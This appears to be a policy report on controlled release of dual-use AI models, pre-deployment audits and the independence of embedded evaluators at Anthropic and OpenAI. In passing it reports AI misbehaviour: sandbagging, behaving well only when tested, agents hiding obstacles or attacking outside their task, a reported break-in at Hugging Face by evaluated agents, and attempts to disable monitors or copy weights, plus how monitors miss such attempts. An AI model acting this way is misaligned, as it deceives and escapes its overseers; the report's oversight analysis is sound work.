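Biological design models are a hard test for any such standard. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

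Current checklists can miss relevant work. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models, on the grounds that its method runs on existing tools and no new pretrained model is being released. This is a fair reading of the question, which therefore doesn't cover better ways to use models that are already public.

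Suppose a university team submits a paper on a model that designs proteins to attach to chosen targets on human cells. Chemists could use the model to look for medicines, but someone else might use it to design a toxin. The team wants to publish the paper, code and weights. A standard that combined the proposals above might handle the case as follows.

The authors fill in a form when they submit, describing the advance, its likely uses and misuses, and the modest computing power they needed. They request public disclosure for every component because they removed known toxins from the training data. They confirm that they have not yet posted the weights.

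The conference has published a list of paper types that always go to a risk panel, so referral does not depend on a reviewer noticing the danger. The list includes biological design models with weights. Ordinary reviewers assess the science, while the panel, which includes biosecurity specialists and a drug researcher, examines the model at a secure host.

The host's staff train the model a little further on public data, and much of the missing ability returns, so the authors' safeguard would not survive an open release. The panel compares full release, publication without weights, and publication with controlled access to the weights. It finds that defenders would gain little from public weights, while medical researchers would lose a good deal if nobody could use the model, so it recommends controlled access. The authors object that small laboratories in poorer countries may struggle to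 prove they are legitimate. In response, the panel adds free access, a ten-day limit for decisions and a right of appeal.

The program chairs accept the paper on these terms. The authors publish the general method, the overall results and examples with harmless targets. An outside custodian, like the one that holds restricted data for *Science*, keeps the weights, the prepared training data and the code for further training. Each recipient agrees to conditions on how the files may be used. The authors narrow their claim that the model is safe to release openly to one about what it did in their tests. Before publication, the chairs check that the custodian has the files. The restrictions end after a year unless the panel renews them.

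Two recent papers support parts of this arrangement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much language models help people with little biology training, reports combined results and leaves out operational detail, according to its impact statement. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, suggests tiered access for some dual-use abilities but recommends safeguards in all models for the ability to evade DNA order screening.

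The main difficulty is capacity. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, so papers on a hundred biological models would take 4,000 to 6,000 hours. Without paid specialists and a short list of triggers for review, a conference's panel would soon have a backlog.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Authors can also treat controlled access as the first step towards a wider release. OpenAI made this approach well known in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full trained model because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The company first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then versions with 355 million in May and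 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, was released on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

OpenAI left gaps between releases to allow time to analyse risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019). Four research organisations studied the model during this time. In its final announcement, OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

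That could mean that caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Other developers had also been catching up. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI had said in August that misuse or partners' findings could change the plan, but not how much misuse it would take.

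In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access by user instead of by model size. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, only to members of the Project Glasswing consortium, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. The company said it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

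The consortium included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access to find and fix flaws in their own software. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, quotes Anthropic as saying Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available but eventually wanted users to deploy similar ones safely. By September it had apparently taken that step. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal website, Anthropic now offers one model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. Vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

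The restriction on Mythos Preview had a clearer purpose than the one on GPT-2, because software companies could repair flaws during the delay, whereas nobody could make the public less ready to believe fluent text. In this respect it resembles coordinated disclosure. But Anthropic chose the partners and decided when to move to the next stage. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and others evaluated the model independently, yet Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims. A standard could improve on both cases by requiring developers to state, before the first stage, what evidence would justify the next one and who would examine it.

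### Objections

Authors can easily get around a conference standard by posting a preprint. The team in the invented case could have posted everything online on the first day. A conference can respond by refusing papers whose authors release restricted material before the panel decides, much as ACL applies its disclosure rule to preprints. This gives authors who need conference publications for their careers a reason to wait. Even if they post a preprint, withholding the weights gives some protection, at least against attackers who cannot train their own model.

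The reply does not work for people who don't need a conference, or for models already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Model repositories could ask for the same form as conferences, but they could not recover existing copies.

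A second objection is that companies already withhold results for commercial reasons, and a standard would give them a more respectable excuse. Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company's motive is safety or commercial advantage. A panel with access to the material can judge this better. Under the three-tier proposal, it could move evidence to the public tier if it found the evidence was not sensitive enough for controlled disclosure. The company could still refuse to publish the evidence, but it could no longer claim in that paper that it was doing so for safety.

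Companies might then avoid conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. Many company researchers probably do, but the companies probably have less need of it for their main products. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in its own 244-page document, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and did not need a conference's approval to publish it.

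The most serious objection is that secrecy stops other people from checking safety claims. EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI in 2019 for hinting at GPT-2's dangers without backing them up. Under the three-tier proposal, authors must either let qualified outsiders see the evidence or give up the claim. That is much better than taking a company's word, but a panel of seven will miss errors that thousands of readers might find. In biology, withholding a toxin sequence made a mistaken claim harder to correct. Restrictions should therefore cover as little material as possible and expire unless someone can justify renewing them.

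## What does a pre-deployment audit examine, and what access does it need?

Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, so readers could not tell how well the missing evidence supported the company's conclusions. An auditor can read such evidence on the public's behalf, but the value of the auditor's opinion depends on how much the company lets the auditor see. Companies and evaluators disagree about how much access auditors should have.

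### From one model to the whole company

The fullest proposal for such audits, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft or sabotage of the model or users' data, and harm that grows out of people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on it.

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harm involving AI. The list covered every case except those that didn't involve a frontier system, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a book. It deliberately leaves out slower social changes, including people losing skills that they hand over to AI.

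An audit that covers only the product on sale can mislead people about the company, even if its findings about the product are correct. Staff may be using an internal model with wider permissions than the public version. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the tests, so customers never use the system that was audited. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm once other software lets it use tools and work unattended for hours. Even if the public service is well protected, a thief could steal poorly secured model weights and run the model without any of the public safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

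Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Computing records can point to a training run the company has not mentioned. Auditors would also examine decision-making by asking who is responsible for what, what incentives the writers of safety documents had, and whether staff habitually cut corners. The answers help them judge how far to trust everything else the company gives them.

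### The four assurance levels

Auditors cannot check everything, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how much an auditor has accepted without checking. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; selected documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 |
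| Moderate assurance | Several months or more | Some access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing and decisions; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| High assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed computing records; any employee, system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
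| Very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

With **limited assurance**, an auditor can report finding no obvious problems. Testers would probably notice if a model wrote working attack code in response to standard tests, or if the company's documents contradicted its policies. They would miss an ability that takes unusual skill to elicit, and they accept most of the company's statements without checking them. In the proposal's example, auditors with three weeks of query access find no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a conclusion applies only to the system tested, and only for a short time.

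With **moderate assurance**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that customers are using the tested version, and compare written policy with what staff describe. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

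With **high assurance**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most concealment, including a large secret training run. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think that when the stakes were very high, someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on this level.

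**Very high assurance** is meant to withstand deliberate, well-funded deception. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement. Several teams would work independently, inspect sites without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could still miss a method of evasion they had not anticipated.

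Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, moderate assurance for the most advanced. They thought moderate assurance would be feasible by mid-2026. High assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon.

According to one assessment, the best existing practice in December 2025 reached limited assurance, and most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. One of the first examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Some later reviews have been just as restricted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They say they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report,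 which let them judge the company's reasoning but not test the model.

Other arrangements give outside assessors more access. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator thezvi. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In principle, this is enough time and access for moderate assurance on some questions. Until the assessors publish what they could and could not check, it seems safest to say that practice has reached limited assurance and is moving towards moderate.

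### What companies and evaluators want

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the companies' view, describing three purposes for which the group's members use outside assessors. Assessors may confirm the company's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or checking whether the results justify the conclusions. They may instead apply different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. They may also supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

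This last kind of help is useful, but it is not an audit, because a biologist who designs a company's test is poorly placed to give an independent opinion on it later. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts some open-ended assessments from the company's own staff, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. Brundage and colleagues say internal audit departments are too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own.

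The two proposals also differ in scope. The Forum concentrates on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It explicitly excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance. An assessor who followed its approach might test a model's knowledge of pathogens thoroughly without asking who had the authority to delay the launch.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could begin operating outside the company's control, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". It covers fewer kinds of risk than Brundage and colleagues propose, but it includes the company's internal operations, which product tests leave out.

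The Frontier Model Forum says that companies should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want access to grow with the risk and the level of assurance, up to and including the weights. Both match access to purpose, so they could agree about a simple test, but they would disagree if an auditor became suspicious halfway through and asked for something outside the original plan. Under the Forum's approach, the developer largely decides what is necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the audit, and to draw a negative conclusion if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors may.

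According to NDTV, METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Interviews go beyond the documents and model access that the Forum concentrates on. NDTV also reports that METR's staff still cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Those exclusions may be reasonable, but an auditor giving high assurance could not accept all of them.

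Companies are right to worry about leaks, because thieves could steal the model's weights from an auditor who has a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, or that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. Companies use similar methods when they examine each other's books before a merger. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

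### From queries to interviews

A tester who can only send queries to a model can still find serious problems. If the model gives working instructions for an attack, the tester has shown that the model has a dangerous ability and that its safeguards can fail. A refusal or a wrong answer is much harder to interpret. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to but refuse. A separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have written a poor prompt. The model may also have deliberately performed below its ability, which evaluators call "sandbagging".

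Auditors can rule out some of these explanations without access to the weights. The company can switch off its filters and provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. The model's written reasoning may show why it gave a poor answer, provided it accurately reflects how the model reached that answer. The company can also share the probabilities the model assigned to words it did not choose, which can show how close it came to a different answer.

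An auditor with access to the weights can train the model a little further and see whether a missing ability returns. Auditors can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test or held something back. They do not need their own copy of the weights for this, because the company can run their experiments on its own secure machines.

Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Combined with records of how the company rewarded the model, the data can also show whether training encouraged bad behaviour. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer should be able to say that it did not reward a model for subverting its own alignment or control mechanisms. Auditors cannot settle that question by querying the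 finished model, because it may behave well in every test despite having learned something else in training.

Logs are evidence of what a model did in ordinary use, and they can show how many times the company ran a test before reporting a score. Records of computing use can reveal undocumented work. But Brundage and colleagues warn that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors giving limited or moderate assurance will probably have to trust the company's figures.

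Audits work best when they combine documents with interviews. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safety documents describe how a system should work and may not reflect how it works in operation. For example, a launch checklist might have every required signature, but one signer might tell an auditor privately that she had an hour to read 200 pages. The auditor can then request the meeting records to check whether other signers had as little time.

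### What evaluators cannot conclude from tests

No tester can put a model in every situation it will meet after launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations as proxies and says a central research question is how well their results carry over to unfamiliar situations. A good result on OpenAI's evaluations for GPT-6.2 is evidence about failures that OpenAI already knew to look for, such as agents attacking computers outside their task or hiding obstacles that stopped them from finishing it.

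Models may also detect that they are being tested, and may behave well only when they do. More capable models are better at noticing made-up data or an obstacle that seems too convenient, so a test that is realistic for one generation may look artificial to the next.

OpenAI studied models of its own that often "metagame", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for and how it will be scored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because a model ignores a warning when it infers that the test measures whether it can finish the job. The models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them. But an auditor could not report a failure rate from such a test as the rate to expect after launch. Outsiders would need OpenAI's production data to repeat the study.

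Tests also have more ordinary problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small changes in a request's wording can alter the results, and that the same model may answer the same request differently each time. The success of attempts to break safeguards depends heavily on the skill of the people making them. A team of ten experts may fail for a month, and a stranger may then break the safeguards once millions of people are using the product.

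Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is that people lose control of AI. She argues that companies do not usually make standard claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because the field cannot develop standards from judgements that others cannot inspect.

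Her objection is strong for claims about a model's hidden tendencies but weaker for many factual claims that an audit would also cover. An auditor can already find out whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it released the version it tested, and whether anyone overruled the safety team. On hidden tendencies, an honest auditor can describe the evidence and its gaps but should not certify that a model is safe.

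### Risks before the launch

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Before its release, a model with unintended goals might start running copies of itself inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor.

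Apollo Research gives the example of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described the incident in an investigation published that August. Apollo says the problem arose long before a final check could have caught it. It adds that many risks depend equally on the model and on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. An auditor who receives only the finished model cannot examine these procedures.

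Developers collect some of the relevant evidence themselves. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour across training steps and uses them to decide how to proceed. An outside auditor who arrived just before launch could read the records but could not question a decision before the company acted on it.

The Frontier Model Forum considers outside tests most valuable on versions that represent what the company will deploy, because quirks of an unfinished model may disappear before release. Late testing makes sense for assessing what customers could do with the product. But to learn what the model might do to the company building it, auditors have to examine the unfinished versions that staff are already using.

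### One claim from evidence to opinion

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. One claim Apollo is due to assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The hypothetical audit below examines a similar claim at a moderate level of assurance.

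A company plans to launch a model that its engineers have used since the start of June. At the end of August, it tells the auditors that the model "never attempted subversion". The auditors ask which versions the claim covers and what counts as an attempt. Both sides agree on a definition that includes trying to disable a monitor, copy the weights or tamper with another model's training, even if the model fails. Before looking at any data, the auditors write down their methods and the results that would count against the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step because it stops people from adjusting the question to fit the answer.

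The auditors ask for a list of every internal use of the model, the session logs, the software that monitors the sessions, every warning that software produced and a record of how staff responded to each. They also ask for computing records and private interviews. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo similar access for the first stage of Apollo's work, including selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers, according to thezvi.

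The auditors cannot read all two million sessions, so they choose 3,000 at random from those without a warning and find no attempt at subversion. If *n* random sessions contain no attempts, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in a thousand. That would still allow up to 2,000 attempts among two million sessions, so even a large sample cannot show that attempts never happen.

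The monitor's warnings may be better evidence because the software checks every session it covers. To measure how much it misses, the auditors add 200 staged attempts to copies of the logs, and the monitor flags 170 of them, or 85%. They also read all the real warnings and find an innocent explanation for each. However, the 85% applies only to tricks the auditors thought of, and a model with information about the monitor might use others.

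An engineer then mentions in an interview that one research team ran the model without the monitor for the first two weeks of June. The auditors find matching activity in the computing records, but the team kept no session logs. That confirmation matters because, under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

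Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The company may correct factual mistakes in a draft, and the auditors keep a record of its objections. The opinion in this case might read:

> We examined the company's internal use of this model from 1 June to 31 August and provide moderate assurance. We found no attempt at subversion in the monitored sessions. The monitor missed 15% of the attempts we staged, so it may also have missed real ones. We could not assess one team's use of the model from 1 to 14 June because no logs exist. We assumed that the company did not alter the records it gave us. This opinion lapses if the company changes the monitor or gives the model new permissions.

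The auditors have replaced the company's claim with a narrower one that the evidence supports, and a customer can see where the gaps are. The company could drop the word "never" and launch anyway, or it could first improve the monitor and ask for another test. The opinion gives no basis for choosing between these options, because the parties defined subversion but did not agree on how much undetected subversion would be acceptable. A standard would have to set that limit before the audit began.

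### Continuous auditing

Suppose that a week after the launch the company lets the model edit a new set of internal code. The audit opinion no longer holds under its own terms, but a customer who downloaded it the day before would not know. Brundage and colleagues propose live certificates that list the conditions they depend on. A material change would suspend or downgrade a certificate until auditors had looked again.

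They would also set the frequency of checks by how quickly things change. Auditors might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would track what changes fastest, such as the model's responses and settings, and alert the auditors when these moved outside agreed limits. In the invented case, auditors already in place in June could have noticed that one team had no monitor and asked the company to install one, which would have been far more useful than reporting the gap in September.

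Aviation and information security already have approvals that depend on continued compliance, but AI companies update their systems much more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should require a new review. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm auditors and might lead companies to put off useful safety fixes. But companies could avoid reviews by calling their changes minor if the decision were theirs alone. A workable rule would probably list changes that always require review, such as new permissions or a weaker filter, and let auditors sample the rest.

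Continuous access would also let auditors raise a concern while the company could still change a training run or restrict an internal model. However, Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

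## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

An auditor is independent when no financial, personal or contractual tie could bias its findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. Each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated terms with them, and neither had an agreed standard to follow.

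Both companies had already made public promises. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same and said that evaluators would have "employee-like access".

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic described its three tiers of evaluators in a post on 15 October, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Except for a few protected categories of information, Anthropic's employees may share information with the six METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

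Anthropic withholds details such as its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

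METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Readers would then know about a disagreement but not how much the missing text mattered.

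SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

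Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators may misread the evidence, but the same rights would let Anthropic block accurate criticism. An evaluator that hopes to move up a tier also has a reason to soften its first report.

The agreement with Accenture, a large consultancy, raises the more familiar problem of financial ties between a developer and its evaluator. Anthropic announced on 18 September that Accenture would test Anthropic's newest models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled or government source. Neither source exists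 yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is a customer of the other.

Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as owning no shares in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR comes reasonably close to meeting this condition. Accenture does not seem to meet it, though a firm of its size could survive losing the contract more easily than a small non-profit could.

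Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank cannot choose them, set their tier of access or stop inviting them.

### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and gave each a specific task.

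- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has also provisionally agreed to assess the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
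- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training.

OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

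Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The commentator thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but readers of its findings would want to know about the offer.

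OpenAI appears to have more say than Anthropic over who works on outside evaluations. In many cases it can approve each member of the research team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic. It draws on the accounts above, Apollo's announcement as thezvi quotes it, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

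| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of models | Any fee is unreported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, limited to particular models and periods |
| Interviews | Employees may speak as they would to a colleague, outside the protected categories | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo may suggest names |
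| Access the company may refuse | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything technically infeasible to share, risky for security or protected as intellectual property |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion |
| Saying that something is missing | METR may say so and dispute the redaction | Apollo may say so and explain how it affects the conclusions |

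OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable, but an outsider could rarely tell whether OpenAI had kept it, because almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense. A short list of the categories of information that may be withheld, written before anyone knows the findings, leaves less room for argument.

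The rule that Apollo must confirm what employees tell it before publishing is also restrictive. But if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This possibility gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

### The September pledge

Many AI safety researchers said that the November agreements fell well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to discuss their work. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

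OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed.

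OpenAI is right that there is no standard. The White House accord that the leading companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not say how to do it. But Anthropic gave METR broader terms a month earlier, also without a standard. The evaluators had also published minimum conditions in September, in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for control of their own findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The lack of a standard let OpenAI offer each of four organisations different terms, but it does not explain why those terms were narrower than its chief executive had promised.

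Thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but says they do not meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. On any ordinary reading he is correct, because the assessors have some of an employee's access to code and data but much less access to people, such as being able to ask a colleague what went wrong last week.

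### Control over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations over publication who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one of them, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

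Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

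OpenAI had not always followed that practice. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring internal AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future, and Apollo's November terms are better on this point.

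The companies say they worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in AI evaluation because the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones a reader needs to judge the model's risk.

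The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers would discourage frank interviews. Barring individuals from working at two companies would do less harm than barring whole organisations, because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and can learn from comparing the two companies. Anthropic separates the six METR staff from their colleagues, which protects its secrets with less harm than a ban on whole organisations but also limits what METR can compare.

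### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that the alleged breaches included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

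Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). All three fired researchers denied being the source of a September news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

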